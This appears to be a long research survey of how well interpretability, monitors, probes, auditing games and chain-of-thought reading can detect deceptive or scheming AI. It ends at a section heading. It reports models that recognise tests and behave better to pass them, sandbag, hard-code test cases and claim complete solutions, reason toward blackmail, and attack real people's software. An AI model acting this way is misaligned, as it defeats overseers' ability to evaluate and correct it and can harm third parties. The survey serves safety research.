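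Yudkowsky and Soares also ask what operators would do after a genuine alarm. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* compares AI operators to OceanGate, whose submersible imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. OceanGate had measured changes in hull strain but had no mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls to show which readings were dangerous. But an operator doesn't need a theory of intelligence to switch a system off, and a clear reading of a plan to deceive people would be a good reason to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that every company would stop, and *AGI Ruin* adds that if one refused to run the system, another might build its own two years later. That would be a failure of companies and governments, and it could happen even if the system were perfectly transparent.

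Yudkowsky and Soares support interpretability research. They once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it, and Yudkowsky applauded a demonstration by Transluce, a research lab, that found why a small model said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Some of the activations involved were related to dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9, and the model answered correctly once the researchers suppressed them. But the engineers who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could say exactly what every number in it meant, and by that comparison Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has come between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way it needs to go. Their guess predates the natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, and they give no method for updating it.

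No theorem proves their conclusions, which hold only if a system has aims its operators would reject, can hide those aims from every available tool, and arrives before the tools improve enough. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alarms might work in systems built on a mature theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks even the wider problem of controlling a superintelligence might be solvable with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects people to have neither.

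## The view that partial transparency, combined with other evidence, is the realistic aim

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agrees with the sceptics' main prediction. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) expects no current line of research to produce a highly reliable check on whether a superintelligent system is deceiving its operators. His prediction covers every kind of check, including those that read written reasoning or test behaviour. He does not define "highly reliable" precisely, but suggests something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wants developers to pursue interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several, partly because methods that would fail against a superintelligence may work well on the powerful but weaker systems that come first.

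### What imperfect tools can find

Nanda used to think that only reading a system's internals could expose deception, because a deceptive system can say whatever its operators want to hear but would struggle to disguise its computation. He now thinks this argument holds outside tests to a much higher standard than interpretability, whose tools leave part of the network unexplained. Researchers also have no known correct answers against which to check the explanations they do get. Networks also seem to contain many half-learned rules and special cases around their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception would belong to the cleaner mechanisms, but he isn't sure.

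Finding a mechanism for deception in a model gives an operator good evidence of a problem, but finding none is much weaker evidence that none exists, as Lindsey and colleagues also warned, because nobody knows whether researchers would have to understand 90% of the network or 99.99% to rule deception out. In the discussion under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out the rest and any deception in it. Another reader replied that existing explanations covered at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they addressed. Nanda wrote in the same discussion that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence on a new generation of models in unfamiliar conditions.

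Nanda is tentative about this forecast of where research will lead. He can't predict what a huge number of AI systems doing interpretability research would discover, and he thinks such systems may well exist before superintelligence does.

According to Wiblin, Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability probably dead. He still sees many uses for imperfect tools. A probe takes little compute, so it can screen everything an agent does and call in a slower monitor, such as a language model that reads the chain of thought, only when it flags something. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. If an agent leaves a security hole in important code, researchers can use interpretability to find an explanation that nobody had considered, then check it by other means. Nanda also suggests tests that need no access to activations.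 For example, an operator can ask many copies of a model the same question, without letting them coordinate, and look for inconsistent answers.

### Judging interpretability by its results

In late 2025, Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and looks for a task it can use to test whether a method works on today's models. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought or training a probe.

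The team's experience with sparse autoencoders prompted much of this change. The team spent a good part of 2024 lowering their reconstruction error, but could not say what a given error implied about their usefulness. It learned more from testing them on specific tasks. For example, the researchers had predicted that a probe built on an autoencoder's features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal other researchers had hidden in a model.

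The team's model case comes from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, largely because it recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of contrasting prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction for "this is a test", and removed some of that direction while the model worked:

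h′ = h − α(h₁ − h₂)

Here *h* is the original activation, *h₁* and *h₂* come from the two prompts, and α sets the strength of the subtraction. The rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this one subtraction. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside Sonnet, but they made the test informative again. The 8% is an estimate, because the subtraction weakened the model's awareness of the test without removing it, and changing activations can have side effects that look like misbehaviour.

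Research of this kind can go wrong if the task is a poor stand-in for the real problem. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score very well but miss a careful liar. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs this way, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. The team accepts that ambitious work may yet succeed and regards it as one bet among several. Its disappointment with ambitious methods predates some of those methods' best results, including Anthropic's natural language autoencoders and Jacobian lens.

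### Hendrycks's case against explaining networks part by part

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, would cut back mechanistic interpretability research further. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following each molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by at least a billion to one. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. Compression also tends to lose rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

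Some attempts to explain neural networks have had disappointing results. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that led to a decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT appeared to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tested it on a different collection of text. DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but those neurons explained less when the question format changed slightly.

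The argument from size rules out explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but operators usually ask narrower questions, such as why an agent edited one test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer this kind of pessimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* by arguing that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and try to falsify. The "Texas" step in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small example. Interpretability's poor record is a better reason for caution than model size, but Hendrycks and Hiscott's 2025 verdict that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent" no longer fits a method that Anthropic uses in its audits.

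Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend looking for patterns of activation across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then measuring and adjusting those patterns directly. Anthropic's subtraction on Sonnet 4.5 was this kind of intervention, so in practice Hendrycks and Hiscott would often use the same tools as Nanda's team.

### Trusting what nobody fully understands

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that people are opaque. A driver who picks one parking spot over another often can't say why. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this as knowing more than we can tell.

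One could even argue that operators don't need explanations at all. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it because it worked, though scientists didn't work out its main mechanism until the 1970s. Patients choose surgeons by their results, and a manager trusts a colleague after years of good work without knowing how the colleague's brain works. By this argument, an agent with a long clean record deserves similar trust.

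A record can support a definite claim. If an agent causes harm in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of *n* harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

After a million harmless runs, an operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful runs is below about three in a million. That holds only if somebody would have noticed any harm and if future runs resemble past ones.

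AI systems break the second condition in ways that drugs and surgeons mostly don't. UK AISI reports that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, which a drug in a clinical trial cannot do. Developers may also replace a model within months with a new one that has no record, whereas aspirin remains the same molecule. Surgeons have different weaknesses, so one surgeon's weakness seldom affects every hospital at once. But copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too.

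The comparison with colleagues has a further problem. In a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), Google DeepMind assumed that AI systems inside the company would face oversight at least as strong as its employees do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the company asserted this without demonstrating it. The outside reviewers doubted that people could review output as fast as AI produces it, and expected scrutiny to fall as trust grew. AI systems might also help write the monitors and logs later used to oversee AI systems, whereas companies don't let employees design their own supervision.

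*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that AI systems may produce more work than reviewers can handle long before they produce any that experts can't understand. If reviewers approve work without understanding it, their approval adds nothing to the record.

AI is easier to examine than a surgeon in one respect, because a developer can record and rerun a model's decision, which nobody can do with a surgeon's. Operators therefore have less excuse for relying on a model's track record alone.

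### A good monitor and ten thousand alarms

Suppose an operator's agents complete a million runs and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises

0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, because there are about 10,000 harmless runs for each harmful one. Five harmful runs also raise no alarm. Yet the monitor would score 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94 on OpenAI's g-mean², which is close to perfect.

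If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, checking the 10,094 alarms takes about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. The checking will probably get worse over that time, and someone who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and describes how repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex.

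A second monitor can help a great deal, depending on how the operator uses it and whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Both monitors in the table are assumed to have the error rates above.

| Arrangement | Harmful runs caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 9,999 |
| Alarm only if both fire, independent errors | about 90 | about 100 |
| Alarm if either fires, independent errors | nearly 100 | about 19,900 |
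| Either rule, identical errors | 95 | 9,999 |

If both monitors must agree to raise an alarm, nearly half of the alarms are real, but the monitors miss about five more harmful runs. Accepting an alarm from either one catches almost every harmful run but doubles the reviewers' work. If the two monitors make identical errors, the second adds nothing under either rule.

Real monitors fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of the first monitor's false alarms come from legitimate security work that looks like hacking to both monitors. The second monitor will confirm all 5,000 of these and about 50 of the rest, leaving reviewers with about 5,050 false alarms to check instead of 100.

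### When safeguards fail together

The same arithmetic applies to whole safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, and a single technique that fails 1% of the time would be safer than all ten.

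It takes very little sharing to lose most of the benefit. Let *c* be the chance of some condition that defeats every technique at once, and *q* the chance that each fails independently otherwise. Then

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) qⁿ

With *c* at 1% and ten techniques that each still fail 10% of the time overall, the second term is tiny and the chance that all ten fail together is about 1%. That is a hundred million times higher than if their failures were independent. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would hardly change it, so an operator would do better to look for one that still works under the shared condition, even if it is less reliable in general.

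Dung and Mai took seven techniques for making AI systems safe and judged which of seven conditions would make each fail. Three techniques that developers can apply with few extra resources, all of which train a model on feedback or supervision from people or weaker AI systems, shared almost every weakness. Adjusting a model's internal representations had different weaknesses, failing mainly where a model learns to deceive early in training or generalises badly from its safety training. That supports Nanda's case for interpretability as a separate layer. However, the analysis is purely theoretical and leaves out monitoring and testing, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory.

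Experiments on monitors suggest that a second source of evidence helps more with some models than with others. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents tried to complete a hidden side task without being caught by a monitor. Letting the monitor read GPT-5's reasoning as well as its actions raised the share of attempts it caught by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, or because the monitor already caught Sonnet very often from its actions alone.

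A capable system that wants to evade its operators could defeat every layer of defence at once. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) concedes this, but argues that the system would not know exactly which defences it faced. That uncertainty gives some protection, and operators can preserve it by keeping details of their monitors out of training data. But they can't count on complete ignorance. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that models already know somebody is probably reading their chain of thought.

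### The Loss of Oversight report

In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a study of how long today's combination of safeguards will keep working. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities, and reviewed the literature. They conclude that current methods largely work but depend on features of today's models that developers never guaranteed, such as reasoning in readable text. They identify more than twenty ways these features could weaken, and some of the pressures are already visible.

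The report rates each of these for likelihood and severity. Taylor explains that "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems take over all AI research and development. A problem at the highest of the four severity levels would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. The ratings are expert judgments and do not cover systems far more capable than people.

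The number of possible problems matters as much as the rating of any one. If there were twenty, each with an independent 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But many problems share causes, such as more training or greater capability. This makes it more likely that none occur, but also that several occur together, which is worse for an operator who relies on layers of oversight.

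The layers also differ in maturity. Taylor and colleagues consider the chain of thought the most informative source at present, but under significant pressure. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, because some harmful acts are obvious from the log, but it misses those that look innocent. Developers have started to use probes in some products, but the more advanced tools for reading activations are not mature enough to make up for losses in other layers. Training models to be honest about their own conduct is mostly in its early stages, though many of the experts thought it could become a central method with enough effort.

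The experts disagreed on several questions that affect how much an operator can expect from the whole combination:

- Some expect latent reasoning, which happens in activations and never appears as text, to replace written reasoning. Others don't.
- They differ on whether operators can prevent harm by monitoring actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones. If they can, developers need less evidence about a model's aims before release.
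- Honeypots are staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The experts dispute whether a model's conduct in them says much about its conduct elsewhere.
- It is also unclear whether a model that learns honesty in training will stay honest in use.

Taylor and colleagues advise developers to use a variety of methods now, to state which features of a model their safety arguments depend on, and to forecast how long those features will last. They also recommend keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, as independent checks on the rest. The sources kept out should not be likely to fail for the same reasons as those developers train against.

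## Can examiners find what a model conceals?

An operator who examines a model and finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the model is honest or the examination was poor. Researchers measure how good an examination is with auditing games, in which they plant a secret in a model and ask people who don't know the secret to look for it.

Anthropic ran an influential auditing game in March 2025, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective, to earn high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that examined the model found the objective. The game also introduced the technique of having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal information the model has learned to conceal when writing as the assistant.

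Three successes out of four are encouraging, but all four attempts involved the same secret in the same model. Researchers also can't easily repeat such a game, because people who have learned the secret can't search for it again.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger, reusable collection of models and used an AI agent instead of human examiners. The collection contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another praises the work of Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. A third writes special cases into its code to pass impossible tests, much as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Ghosh's experiments, and presents the result as a complete solution.

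Each behaviour has four model versions. Two learned it from invented documents that describe it, and two from sample conversations that demonstrate it. In each pair, one version was trained more strongly than the other not to confess.

The examining agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It talked to each version, used any extra tool the researchers had provided, and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. This rule is generous, because a human examiner might still have to rule out as many as nine wrong guesses. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

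The tools that helped most did not involve the model's internals. When a second model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue as raw text, the success rate rose to 58.0%. With the same kind of help, having the target write the user's messages reached 53.2%, and starting the target's reply for it reached 51.6%. Without a helper, none of the three techniques did better than chat, and the agent often used them badly or not at all.

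Tools that read or change activations had mixed results. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points, partly because the agent followed misleading evidence instead of asking questions that would have worked. Activation oracles were among the better tools. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group, though they helped with particular secrets. For example, the agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in one run out of 16 with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, but in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with either of two chat-based tools.

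Even accurate evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. When it examined the version of the model that cheats on impossible tests, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never gave the model a task whose tests it could not pass honestly. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. They expect more capable agents to make better use of the same tools, so the poor results may be partly due to the agent's limits.

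### Searching for deliberate underperformance

Every model in AuditBench conceals something, so the collection can't show how often an examiner would wrongly flag a model that conceals nothing. A game that UK AISI ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic did include such models, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by performing worse than one could. Developers choose safeguards partly based on tests for dangerous abilities, so a model that sandbags could reach users with too few safeguards.

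A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which ones sandbagged. Of the two that did, Cedar performed like a much smaller model on a broad range of tasks unless its prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. Some of the other models had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning or overusing double negatives.

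Cedar's mistakes looked natural. One question asked for the number of musical instruments in a list that included a couch, four chairs and five trombones. Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and answered 8 without it. The small model it resembled was also wrong, answering 6, so an examiner had little reason to suspect Cedar from the wrong total alone.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and use deception probes. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two guilty models.

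In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It identified Cedar and cleared one of the innocent models. But it became less sure about Oak, which it had judged correctly before, and ended with two right answers out of five. Later analysis suggests that training Oak on the hacking challenges would have exposed it, but the team ran out of time to do so.

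The game shows that a competent team with access to a model's internals can be confidently wrong. It doesn't show that the methods are worse than guessing, because someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, and two or fewer half the time. With one blue team and so few models, the game also can't give reliable error rates.

UK AISI counts ten methods in the study. Researchers tried some of them only after they knew which models were guilty.

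| Method | How it fared |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and made innocent models look guilty |
| Prompting for full performance | Unreliable, with one correct alarm (about Oak) among many false ones |
| Having the model write as the user | Ineffective |
| Deception probes | Correct about one sandbagger on many tasks, but harmless habits caused false alarms |
| Probes trained to detect sandbagging | Promising, but only tried afterwards |
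| Adding noise to the activations | Promising, but only tried afterwards |
| Sparse autoencoders | Promising, but only tried afterwards |
| Training on a correct answer from the same test | Restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but also improved some innocent models |
| Training on answers from other tests | Ineffective |
| Training the model not to refuse | Ineffective |

Training on the same test worked best, and it needed only one correct answer. Improvement after this training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, because a model that was not sandbagging may improve too. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use the training for now to remove any sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities. Developers would then not have to establish whether the model had been holding back. The method requires a correct answer, which may be impossible to get for tasks that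 no person can do.

### Probes as detectors

Relying on the deception probes would have led the blue team to somewhat better conclusions. The team did not trust them enough to do so, because the probes were hard to validate and nobody could be sure where to set the alarm threshold.

The threshold matters because a probe gives only a score. Suppose the scores on ordinary text follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An alarm set to go off above 2.33 will then go off falsely on 1% of ordinary text. If a model has a harmless habit, such as using double negatives, that raises its scores by 1 on average, the false alarm rate becomes about 9%. If the habit raises them by 2, the rate becomes about 37%. An error rate measured on one model can therefore be badly wrong for another. An operator could correct for this using text from the same model that is known to be honest,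 but having such text would mean already knowing a good deal about the model.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind built probes on the features of sparse autoencoders, but this mostly did not make the probes more reliable on unfamiliar data. Sparse autoencoders also helped little in AuditBench, where examiners did not know what to look for, even though they should have a bigger advantage in that situation.

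Developers already use probes despite these errors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow, and then people respond. The later layers can dismiss false alarms, so the probes don't need to be precise. But if those layers check only what the probes flag, they can't catch what the probes miss.

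### Planted and natural secrets

A planted secret may be unusually easy to find, since researchers add it in a short round of training on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. An unwanted aim that developed gradually over months of broad training might be spread through the network, with no small, readable change to find. Taylor and colleagues likewise suspect that it is easier to elicit full ability from a password-locked model than from one that sandbags to serve an aim of its own.

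There are also reasons to think that a planted secret is harder to find than one that arises by itself. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so they never had to reason about whether or how to do it. A model that decided to sandbag by itself might have to plan, and a monitor could read the plan in its chain of thought. The red team also chose its models and tests to mislead the examiners, whereas nobody deliberately hides an accidental flaw. Examiners would lose this advantage if the model itself were trying to resist the examination.

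The way a secret is planted in a model greatly affects how often examiners find it. In AuditBench, average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 secrets. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model with a secret that nobody planted, so an examiner's score on either group is a poor predictor of success on such a model.

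Researchers have found some concealment that nobody planted, such as the misleading "No_macro_used" variable in Claude Mythos Preview's code. The model's activations revealed a purpose for the variable that its reasoning did not mention. In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov argues that this one finding should change how people think about monitoring. The finding is good evidence that reading activations can expose a real trick, but it doesn't establish how often this works, since nobody knows how many similar tricks the same tools missed. Auditing games are designed to measure that success rate.

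### Measuring evaluation awareness

Most examinations also depend on a model behaving in a test roughly as it does in use. It may not do so if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that such a model might sandbag or present itself as safer and more cooperative than it is.

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. Such remarks have quickly become common. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to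 the system card summarised in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined both whether four models tended to distinguish tests from real use and how well they could do so. The study mainly tested whether the models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company.

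Developers can also look in a model's activations for unspoken awareness of being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share was much higher in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI system, such as those about resisting shutdown.

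The highest figure is for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that, in Anthropic's method, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge then gives a score from 1 to 10. Only scores of 6 or higher count towards the 43%, and they require a link between the awareness and a concrete choice the model made. A passing thought that this could be a test would count towards a figure like UK AISI's but not Anthropic's.

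How worrying 96% is depends on how often the model also suspects a test in ordinary use, which is much harder to measure. If it suspects a test in 90% of real tasks and behaves well whenever it is suspicious, it would behave well nearly all the time. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, it could behave well in almost every test and differently in almost all real tasks.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes how the company combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each method falls short. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarises OpenAI's point that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answer that evaluators expect. Inconsistent data or unrealistic replies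 from a tool can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

### What recognition does to behaviour

Early experiments suggested that recognising a test makes models behave better. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found in 2025 that reasoning about being in a test reduced a model's covert actions. An operator who assumed this was always true could treat test results as an overestimate of good behaviour and correct them downwards.

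More recent findings make the correction harder. Google DeepMind researchers, quoted in the same essay, found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised that a scenario was artificial. The effect depended on how Gemini interpreted the scenario's purpose, and it acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest. In one case, it reasoned that the "solution" to the puzzle was to blackmail a character named Kyle.

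Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found something similar at OpenAI. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was about. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the correct objective of the evaluation raised their success substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it.

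This may explain a seemingly contrary result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that this was a test and that the test was about behaviour, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the second piece of information caused the drop. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

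A model may also misbehave because it believes that nobody real will suffer. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test, because it may have behaved well for that reason alone.

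### Whether internals can rescue a recognised test

If developers can find a model's awareness of being tested in its activations, they can try to suppress it and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a related experiment on the same model. The researchers looked at features that had become much more prominent during alignment training, many of which related to fakery, such as suspicious content, fiction or machine-written text. When they suppressed some of these features, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which brought it closer to its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

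*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card that reports a similar experiment on another Claude model. Suppressing one direction in the model's activations, which separates tests from ordinary conversations, made the model mention tests less and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. Suppressing random directions had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the increase was not just a side effect of changing the activations. Even with its awareness of tests reduced, the model misbehaved less than an unaltered Sonnet 4.5, though more than an unaltered Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

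These experiments are the best argument for giving evaluators access to a model's internals. An outside tester who can only read text would have seen the 0% for Sonnet 4.5 and could not have corrected it. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to become better at concealing that they recognise a test, which would leave such testers with even less evidence.

Developers don't always report how awareness affects their test results. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, but gives little or no information about whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't adjust the other results to account for awareness.

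Discarding the tests that a model recognised could leave an operator with too few to support a strong conclusion. Out of 1,000 tests, 570 would remain if the model recognised 43%, but only 40 if it recognised 96%. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, the operator could be 95% confident only that its true rate of misbehaviour was below about 7%. The 40 would also be a misleading sample. Mythos Preview's suspicion was strongest in the most dangerous scenarios, so discarding recognised tests would mostly remove the ones that the operator cares about.

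OpenAI has tried to make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which researchers take real conversations with a recent model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off at a certain point. The new model then writes the next reply. Real conversations contain few of the oddities that give an invented scenario away, and OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* reports that the method seems to significantly reduce models' awareness of being tested. But it finds only problems that are reasonably common in current use. Researchers would have to simulate about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in a million. A conversation in which the model could do something catastrophic may never have happened, in which case researchers would have none to start from.

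Invented scenarios are therefore still necessary for the rarest and worst cases, and so are tools that show whether a model believes the scenarios are real. These tools also need checking. A probe for evaluation awareness learns from examples that researchers have labelled as tests or real use, and it might respond to the style of the examples instead of what the model believes. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that validating such a probe requires data from actual deployment. If a model behaves well only in tests, researchers would get this data after the model was already in use.

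## Will reasoning stay in readable text as models improve?

Operators who read a model's reasoning, in tests or in ordinary use, need the model to keep writing its reasoning down and to have little control over what the text reveals. Researchers measured both properties repeatedly during 2026, and the results got much worse within six months.

### Control over written reasoning

To keep a plan out of its chain of thought, a model has to work on the plan while writing about something else. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested a harmless version of this skill. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an established test with one instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words, or add a given word to every sentence. The score was the share of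 chains of thought that followed the instruction.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning. In one example, a model has to reason about a genetics problem without mentioning the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions of this kind 5% of the time. None of the models scored above 15.4% on the tests, and the lowest score was 0.1%. The models often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, which shows they had understood it. They followed instructions better in their answers.

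Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. The control score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Since developers were extending both the reasoning and this kind of training, the trends looked good for monitoring. Telling models they were being monitored raised their scores only slightly.

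OpenAI said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. It treated the test as an early warning and began publishing the scores in its system cards. A high score would show that a model can change its written reasoning to follow instructions, which would make that text weaker evidence. It wouldn't show that the model is hiding anything, since a model needs no bad motive to follow an instruction about capital letters.

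### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

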